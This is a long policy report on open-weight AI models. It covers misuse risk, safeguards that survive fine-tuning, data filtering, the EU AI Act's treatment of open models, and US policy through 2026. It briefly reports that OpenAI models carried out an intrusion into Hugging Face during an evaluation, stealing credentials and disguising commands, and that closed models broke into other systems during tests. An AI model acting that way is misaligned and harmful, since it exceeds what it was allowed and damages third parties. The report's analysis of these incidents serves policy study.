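Known cases are a poor guide to how often attackers use open models rather than closed ones, because no company can monitor a model running on an attacker's own machine. Victims may not know which kind of model attacked them. After the July 2026 intrusion into its servers, Hugging Face could not tell whether a closed or an open model had carried out the attack, even with more than 17,000 logged events. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is still some evidence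 that the models of that time did not make catastrophe easy.

### The Hugging Face investigation

That intrusion began with a malicious dataset, which the attacker used to run code on a Hugging Face computer. The attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected signs of the intrusion. When the company sent the attacker's commands to closed models through their commercial services to work out what had happened, the providers' filters blocked the requests.

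Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the logs were not sent to an outside service. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. In a later technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The attacker had disguised many of its commands, and the investigators deciphered most of them with open models, mainly GLM-5.2.

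On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. Closed models therefore made the attack and an open one helped the defence, which is good evidence for a benefit of open weights that marginal-risk studies rarely measure. Kapoor and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem, which is that a filter has trouble telling whether a request to find a flaw comes from an attacker or a defender.

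Companies with closed models could solve that part without any open release by vetting security teams in advance and lifting the filters for them. A team that must keep its data in-house would still need a model it can run itself, though not necessarily the newest one. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready before an attack. Hugging Face makes money from open models, but it published its disclosure before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was responsible. A single case cannot show whether open models help defenders more often than attackers.

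### Safeguards that survive modification

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that users cannot remove, by making models resist harmful fine-tuning or forget dangerous knowledge after training. Özcan and her co-authors note criticism that these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined user, but they think it is too early to dismiss the methods. In a 2024 paper on evaluating these safeguards, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

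In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the filtering held up against as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability on unrelated subjects. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

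The results for gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets before training it. Wallace and colleagues then found that it scored about the same on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained on the full biology data. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is much milder than removing the dangerous part, but it does suggest that developers should measure the effect of filtering instead of assuming it. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

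Filtering training data is probably less useful against hacking. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was usually for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. A better programming agent will avoid many of these failures without having read anything about attacks, and a developer cannot filter out programming without ruining the product.

Anthropic sees promise in its own research on "modular training strategies", which it conducted with the American software company AE Studio. Amodei's post gives no figures for how much modification the safeguards survive or how much they reduce a model's useful ability, so it cannot justify publishing a dangerous model. The method would first have to withstand an adversary like the one in the gpt-oss study, with skill, money and a web browser.

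### Why a low marginal risk does not settle the next release

Researchers have measured test scores, laboratory tasks and progress through simulated networks, and they have to infer the effect on the number of real attacks from those measurements. For biology, specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The top of Hong and colleagues' range for mid-2025 models is well below fivefold. The same forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory, with or without AI, so their outbreak prediction is informed guesswork.

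None of the human trials compared people using an open model with people using a closed model whose safeguards were on. A government would most want this comparison before restricting publication. Nobody can assume that the closed model would help attackers less, because Zhang and colleagues' participants easily got past the safeguards.

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk covers only one release at one time, and several small increases can add up to a serious danger. Suppose a score of 70 on some test of dangerous ability marks the point at which novices can do serious harm, and the best open model scores 40. If each new open model scores 5 points more than the last, the sixth reaches 70, though each developer can correctly say that its model adds only 5 points to what is already public. Wallace and colleagues warned that their own method has this limitation, and advised developers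 to consider a model's absolute level of danger too.

Absolute scores can also mislead a government that uses nothing else. Once a model scoring 65 is public, banning one that scores 70 may protect few people, and the ban still has drawbacks. The fifth release in this example deserved more attention than its 5 points suggested because it would make the sixth look harmless. Governments could address this by also comparing every new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model on a particular date.

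An assessment can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections and that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical. It advises developers to test again whenever they change the training data, the model's tools or the way they release it. Both biology trials used models from 2025, so they also need repeating. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier, and they expect both models and users' skills to improve.

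## How does EU law treat open models?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which applies directly in all 27 member states, does not forbid publishing model weights. It exempts most open models from some paperwork, but not the most capable ones. Developers of the most capable models must assess the dangers of those models before and after release. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to withdraw a model.

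### How the exemption came about

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The draft regulated AI systems by what people use them for, so software that ranks job applicants would have faced strict rules and a spam filter almost none. It had no separate rules for models that can do many different tasks. In the spring of 2023, the European Parliament was preparing to add rules for these models, which it called "foundation models".

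People who give models away feared that the new rules would cover them too. In April 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that compiles free training data, argued in an open letter to Parliament that requiring developers to monitor what other people did with their models could make open release impossible in Europe and would favour the largest companies.

The text that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 exempted free and open-source components, but not foundation models. Developers of foundation models would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, keep documentation and register their models in an EU database, even if they charged nothing for them. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and three other organisations published a joint paper asking for duties in proportion to the developer's means, and for an assurance that uploading a component to a public repository would not by itself make anyone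 subject to the Act.

Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the Council, which represents the national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules on foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. Developers would instead publish "model cards", short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, under a code of conduct with no penalties at first.

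Many people in Brussels saw Mistral's influence in the French position. The Paris start-up, founded that spring, had published its first model in September under a licence with almost no conditions. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that lawmakers should regulate products rather than models, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising the company. Mistral had an obvious interest, but its argument had some force. Writing documentation costs a start-up nearly as much as it costs Google, so the same duties are a heavier burden for the start-up. But this supports lighter rules for small developers whether or not they publish their weights.

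Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations would have heavier duties, whether the models were open or closed. At the time, the Commission thought this threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so it did not affect Mistral. In February 2024, Mistral released its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament complained that the talk of European openness had mainly benefited a large American company.

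### What an open model escapes and what it keeps

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are products, such as chatbots, built around a model. Article 2(12), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, do something that Article 5 prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. Article 50 requires chatbots to let people know that they are dealing with AI, and image generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. At least one part of the Act therefore still applies to most products built with a language or image model.

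Article 25(4) includes a smaller exemption, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025). Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system normally need a written agreement with its maker, but people who publish free and open-source tools and components do not. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

How EU law treats an open model depends first on whether the model counts as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 calculations, which is typical of a model with about a billion weights, and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with fewer calculations can still count if it handles a wide range of tasks, and one trained with more may not if it is very specialised.

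The European Commission's *Article 53*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four duties for developers of general-purpose models and exempts open models from two of them. *Article 54* requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and also exempts open models. Neither exemption covers a model with systemic risk. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

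| Duty | Ordinary model | Open model under a qualifying licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
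| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Lawmakers divided the duties this way because published weights and usage notes give companies much of what the documentation would, but don't reveal the training data or whether the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs. Open developers must therefore still supply that information. The training-data summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. It is less detailed than the data description that the Open Source Initiative asks for, since it would not let a skilled person rebuild the model.

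The AI Act's exclusion of open systems gives developers modest relief. A developer that publishes a serious model usually writes most of the documentation for its own users anyway, and choosing data and handling copyright opt-outs is often harder. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the exclusion "largely formal" because the copyright and training-data duties remain.

### Models with systemic risk

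The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if its abilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Systemic risk covers large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with a biological attack. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a hundred times the threshold for counting as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below that number, based on factors such as its size, its training data and how many people use it.

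In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on how it would apply these rules. Developers must estimate the total training computation before they start, because they buy and schedule computing in advance, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. They may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but they bear the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because the Commission still considers a dangerous model with good safeguards a model with systemic risk. It treats the safeguards as part of how the developer complies.

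Recital 104, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the AI Act, states that transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's duties. Article 55 imposes the same duties on all developers of these models, open or closed. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it themselves, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

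Several of these duties fit open models badly. Protecting weights from theft matters only until release. A developer has to track serious incidents but cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so it would depend on reports from users, hosts or the police. The guidelines also call for reducing risks throughout a model's life, but a developer cannot add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

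The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, also focuses on the period before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, it accepts that monitoring open models is difficult and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Developers don't need official permission to publish. They run the tests, judge the results and report them. The Commission can step in later, but for an open model that may be too late.

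### Which licences count

The exemptions apply only to a "free and open-source licence". The guidelines require that anyone may obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. They give examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- use for research or non-commercial purposes only;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- an extra licence for companies above a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

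The guidelines also exclude a model if its developer makes money from it indirectly, for instance by requiring users to buy support before they can run it, or by offering it only on a website with advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Developers may still sell optional extras or run a paid service alongside a freely available model.

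The Commission is strict about monetisation, but it allows more safety restrictions than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence can forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular groups. A developer may also check who is downloading the model but may not discriminate by country of origin, so an American company that published weights only to Americans could not claim the exemption.

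The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind anyone else, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Thousands of people fine-tune open models and publish the results, and treating them all as providers would impose the duties on hobbyists and hospitals. The Commission therefore treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the modification must use more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

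For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so one chip would need more than two million hours to reach it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now come near this threshold. Developers who cross it must document only their own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

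The one-third rule measures the computing used to modify a model, not the risk the modification adds. Removing an open model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computing, yet may raise the risk of misuse more than spending millions to improve the model's French. The Commission's general test, whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk, could in principle cover the removal of refusals, but the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third rule as the condition for becoming a provider. An academic paper, *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, lists fine-tuning, open-source models and non-commercial models as areas where the Act's scope may create loopholes.

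### Three cases

The first two cases are hypothetical, and the third is Kimi K3. All three use a common rule of thumb that training a language model takes about six calculations per active weight for each token of text.

Suppose a Canadian start-up trains a model with 3 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and publishes it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions. Training takes about 1.8 × 10^23 calculations, so the model counts as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act but is far below the threshold for systemic risk. The start-up needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, but no technical documentation for regulators and no representative in Europe. If a student published the same model with no commercial activity, the Act might not apply, because it defines supplying a model as something people do in the course of business.

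A hypothetical company in Singapore trains a model of 30 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.7 × 10^24 calculations. Anyone can download it, but businesses with more than 10 million dollars in annual revenue must pay. In the Commission's view, the licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption because it charges for use above a certain scale, even though most users would call the model open and would never pay. The company must therefore write both sets of documentation and appoint an EU representative before it publishes the model. It could avoid this by dropping the fee and earning money from an optional paid service.

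Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, is harder to classify. Its only special condition is that very large products must display the model's name (Willison, 2026). The guidelines disqualify licences with usage restrictions that depend on the number of users, but they allow terms that ensure attribution, and this clause arguably fits both descriptions.

Kimi K3's licence more clearly fails to qualify for the exemption, however much computing Moonshot used to train the model. It requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which is close to two of the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms. Moonshot therefore owes both sets of documentation, a European representative, a copyright policy and a training summary. These duties began when Moonshot first offered K3 in the EU. A paid online service counts, so they may have applied from 16 July 2026,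 before Moonshot released the weights.

K3 is probably a model with systemic risk too. With 104 billion active weights, it would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 calculations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, and Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion. The legal total also includes the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about twice the EU threshold.

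If K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot could still try to show that K3 is not among the most advanced models. There is some evidence for this: K3 trails the best American models in hacking and, as The Decoder reports, in mathematics. But it came close to them on popular benchmarks, and the Commission requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If it succeeded, Moonshot would be exempt only from the Article 55 duties, because K3's licence rules out the other exemptions.

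European companies that use K3 are in an easier position. Moonshot is the provider because it made the model available, and Hugging Face does not become one by hosting the files. A company that builds K3 into its own product is responsible for that product. It normally doesn't need Moonshot's agreement, because the licence makes an exception for products that use the model only inside particular features, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

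If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a European company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. That company is then responsible for training that it did not do and may know little about. Meta has come close to excluding the EU in this way. Its licence for the image-reading models in the Llama 3.2 family granted no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although it let them use products that other firms had built with the models.

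### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require developers to reduce risks and impose fines. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the technology governance researcher Christoph (2026) describes these powers as steps the AI Office would normally take in order. Testing can include access to source code. In the most serious cases the Commission can restrict a model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

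Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro maximum applies to any company with turnover below 500 million euros. A start-up with an annual turnover of 20 million euros could in theory be fined three-quarters of that amount, although the Commission has to take the circumstances into account.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Kimi K2 and the DeepSeek models of early 2025 fall into this group. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so that model does not get the extra time.

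The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set concerned safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined the Office's informal talks. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) instead puts the total for both sets at more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name the companies at the time.

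In October the commissioner for digital affairs, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not name, were among the recipients of binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Chinese companies may well include publishers of open models, because most leading Chinese developers release weights and open models are not exempt from the training summary requirement. A request is a first step and does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

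Early enforcement has concerned two separate problems, safety and copyright. The safety requests followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The copyright requests concern missing paperwork, which is probably more common among small open developers than at large companies with legal departments.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, changed little for open models. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those released under a free licence, to December 2027 and August 2028. Wilson Sonsini confirms that it did not change the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models, and the official text shows no change to Article 53. It gave makers of image, audio and text generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. The marking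 requirement covers open generators, although a user who has the code can often remove the marking step.

The package also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model. The AI Office therefore supervises Moonshot's Kimi app, while national regulators supervise most products that other companies build on K3.

### A crude threshold

Lawmakers chose computing power because it is easy to measure and developers know it in advance, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, 2025) that many models were probably above the threshold already, and that DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier abilities with less computing power. He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add direct measures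 of ability.

Raising the threshold would spare ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Most of those will probably be far from the frontier by then, but their developers would still have to notify the Commission and either meet the heavier duties or argue for an exemption.

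Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes training compute an even less reliable measure of ability. This matters especially for open models, whose developers have been accused of relying on it. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to produce the answers, if they are not public, but not the compute used to train the other model. A model could therefore get much of its ability from a system trained far above the threshold and still fall below the threshold itself.

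The Commission can answer much of this criticism by designating individual models. But designation requires evidence and staff, and Christoph describes the AI Office as short of staff and qualified outside evaluators. He cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. An office of that size would find it hard to test every strong open model within weeks of its release.

### Publishers outside the EU

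The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that make a model available in the EU, and the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as making it available there. In theory, a laboratory in Hangzhou that has never sold anything in Europe has the same duties as Mistral.

The Commission would struggle to enforce the rules against a laboratory with no office or assets in the EU. Developers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, partly so that regulators have someone to contact, but developers of qualifying open models are exempt. If a developer should have appointed a representative and did not, the Commission can still write to it and fine it, but may be unable to collect the fine. The developer could also ignore an order to withdraw the model.

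Developers that want European revenue, such as Moonshot, are easier for the EU to influence because they could lose contracts and customers. The EU therefore tends to have the most influence over publishers whose licences fail its open-source test, and the least over those that pass it and sell nothing in Europe.

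## How has the United States treated open models?

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act. Presidents and federal agencies have made most federal policy on open models through orders and reports, which the next president can cancel. A few states have passed laws. At first officials mostly asked whether American companies should be free to publish their models' weights. Since 2025, and especially since Kimi K3, they have also asked whether those companies should be free to use Chinese models.

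### Monitoring instead of restricting

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. That threshold was ten times the one the EU later adopted. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to weigh the risks and benefits of open release and recommend a policy.

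The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications and internet policy, published a report on open models on 30 July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It judged the danger of open models by their marginal risk, and advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and keep the ability to restrict releases if those signs appeared. It also advised monitoring the capability lag between open and closed models, because the best closed models show what open ones will soon be able to do.

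Both the order and the report concerned American releases. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department still tests individual models through CAISI, as it did with K3, but no federal rule sets a test result that would lead the government to stop a release.

### California and New York

California came closer to restricting open release. Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. It barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

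Developers of open models objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, and Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. But the bill still required developers to take reasonable care over versions that other people made. If Meta had published a covered model, and a criminal group had spent $50,000 removing its refusals and then used it to attack a power grid, California's attorney general could have sued Meta for failing to take reasonable precautions. The group would have become the developer of a new model only if its fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 calculations. Very few people spend that much, so the original publisher would have remained responsible for nearly every modified version.

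Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The veto therefore left unresolved how much responsibility an open developer should bear for modified copies of its models.

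Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which relies on disclosure. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Publishing weights counts as a release, so open developers have the same duties, but the law does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

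New York's RAISE Act started out closer to the bill that Newsom vetoed. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of it with duties like California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

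The two laws concern releases, and they currently affect few open ones. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss, which is roughly 3 × 10^24 calculations, or about 3% of the threshold. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs were also well below the threshold.

### The 2025 export rule and the Action Plan

In its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule on advanced chips and model weights. The rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations, to most foreign countries. The Commerce Department exempted all published weights because it judged that the benefits of publication currently outweighed the risks.

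The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Officials reasoned that a malicious foreign buyer would have no reason to smuggle a closed model if a better one was free to download. As open models improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt. The rule restricted the export of closed American model weights, but not the release of open ones. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The administration objected mainly that the rule would hold back American innovation and offend the countries placed in a lower tier for chip purchases.

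Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open release. It argued that open models help start-ups that don't want to depend on a closed supplier, businesses with confidential data, and academics who need to repeat their experiments. It also said some open models could become global standards, and officials wanted those to be American. Developers would still decide whether to release their models, but the government would help researchers and start-ups get computing power and encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The plan asked CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and security risks but did not limit who could use them.

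### The June 2026 order on testing

By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House prepared an order on such models in late May and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

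Under the order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The process is voluntary. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

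The order covers American releases, open or closed, but does not mention open models specifically. It assumes that models are released in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and finally to the public. A developer of open models could follow the same stages, and would have more reason to than a closed developer because it cannot correct its mistakes after publication. But the test measures only hacking ability, so a model could pass and still give dangerous help with biology.

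The order's section on frontier models also did not authorise any mandatory licence for developing, publishing or distributing a model, but this limit applied only to that section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a closed model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 turned Washington's attention back to foreign models in July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that the administration discussed four ways of dealing with them in 2025, but officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked all four options. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times account of several weeks of debate between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House Chief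 of Staff Susie Wiles.

| Option | Whom it would bind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List | American companies that supply them | Considered in 2025 and again in 2026 |
| Official warning against using Chinese models | Nobody, legally | Dropped in 2025 |
| Let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | American hosts | Dropped in 2025 |
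| Use the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains | American users and hosts | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
| Stop cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers | American cloud companies | Weighed in July 2026, then set aside |
| Sanctions | Anyone dealing with the developer under American law | Weighed in July 2026, then held in reserve |

None of these would have stopped an American company from publishing its own weights. Supporters of open models still opposed them, partly because many American companies build on Chinese models and partly out of fear that OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their market position.

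The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei denied Anthropic had ever sought a ban. These statements may be consistent with the Times report, since a company can seek penalties for Chinese developers without asking for a ban on open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

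Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, partly through the July industry letter that Microsoft published. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to defend open models. The Times reported that after this outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

Besides business opposition, concern about China's reaction helped stall the options. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, citing Reuters, reports that a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration then held back because it feared a confrontation with Beijing. This is consistent with Axios' account that officials wanted to protect innovation. Of the options, blacklisting these companies, which include a major chipmaker, would provoke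 China most, while liability for hosts would fall on American companies. In July 2026 Beijing promised reprisals for any penalties, and industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

Adding a developer to the Entity List would also do less than supporters suggest. Axios wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, and in July 2026 Hugging Face could still use Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model to investigate a break-in, because it only ran files that Z.ai had published. A listing could still deter cautious businesses, especially large hosts that need a contract with the developer.

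### Distillation

American officials found a way to criticise Chinese developers without attacking open models. On X, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, officials treat authorised or small-scale distillation as normal, but call it theft when a company uses fraudulent accounts, evades access limits or breaks a supplier's terms on an industrial scale. Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" in such cases.

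Kratsios said the government had evidence that Moonshot had used American models improperly to build K3. In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, named Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory on large distillation campaigns. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

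Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to Claude Fable 5 before announcing K3, which limits how much Fable can explain about K3. Fable was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Fine-tuning on Fable's answers could still have improved K3 noticeably in that time, as the twelve-hour training run by LMSYS suggests, but Moonshot would have done most of the main training before Fable came out. The dates also don't rule out distillation from older Claude models. The House committees that investigated Chinese models nevertheless concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

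Congress has also considered penalties. A House bill from April 2026 would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). The bill's full title refers to "closed-source, American-owned" models (U.S. Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). A bipartisan Senate bill with almost the same aim followed on 5 August (PolicySoup, *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*).

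These measures would punish foreign developers for how they trained their models. They would not limit American releases, and they would limit the use of foreign models only if sanctions made it risky to deal with the developers. They might discourage future distillation by companies that want American customers.

### The August framework

The June order required agencies to design the voluntary testing scheme within 60 days. White House staff reviewed the design with technology companies on 4 August. The government did not plan to publish it, so the public knows about it only through news reports.

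Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people who said the vetting plan would not apply to open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports a clause under which nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them. Both accounts agree that the government will not use the framework against a published model, but it is unclear whether an American developer could, or should, submit an open model for testing before publication. That question matters more for safety than how the framework treats published models, because a test after publication comes too late.

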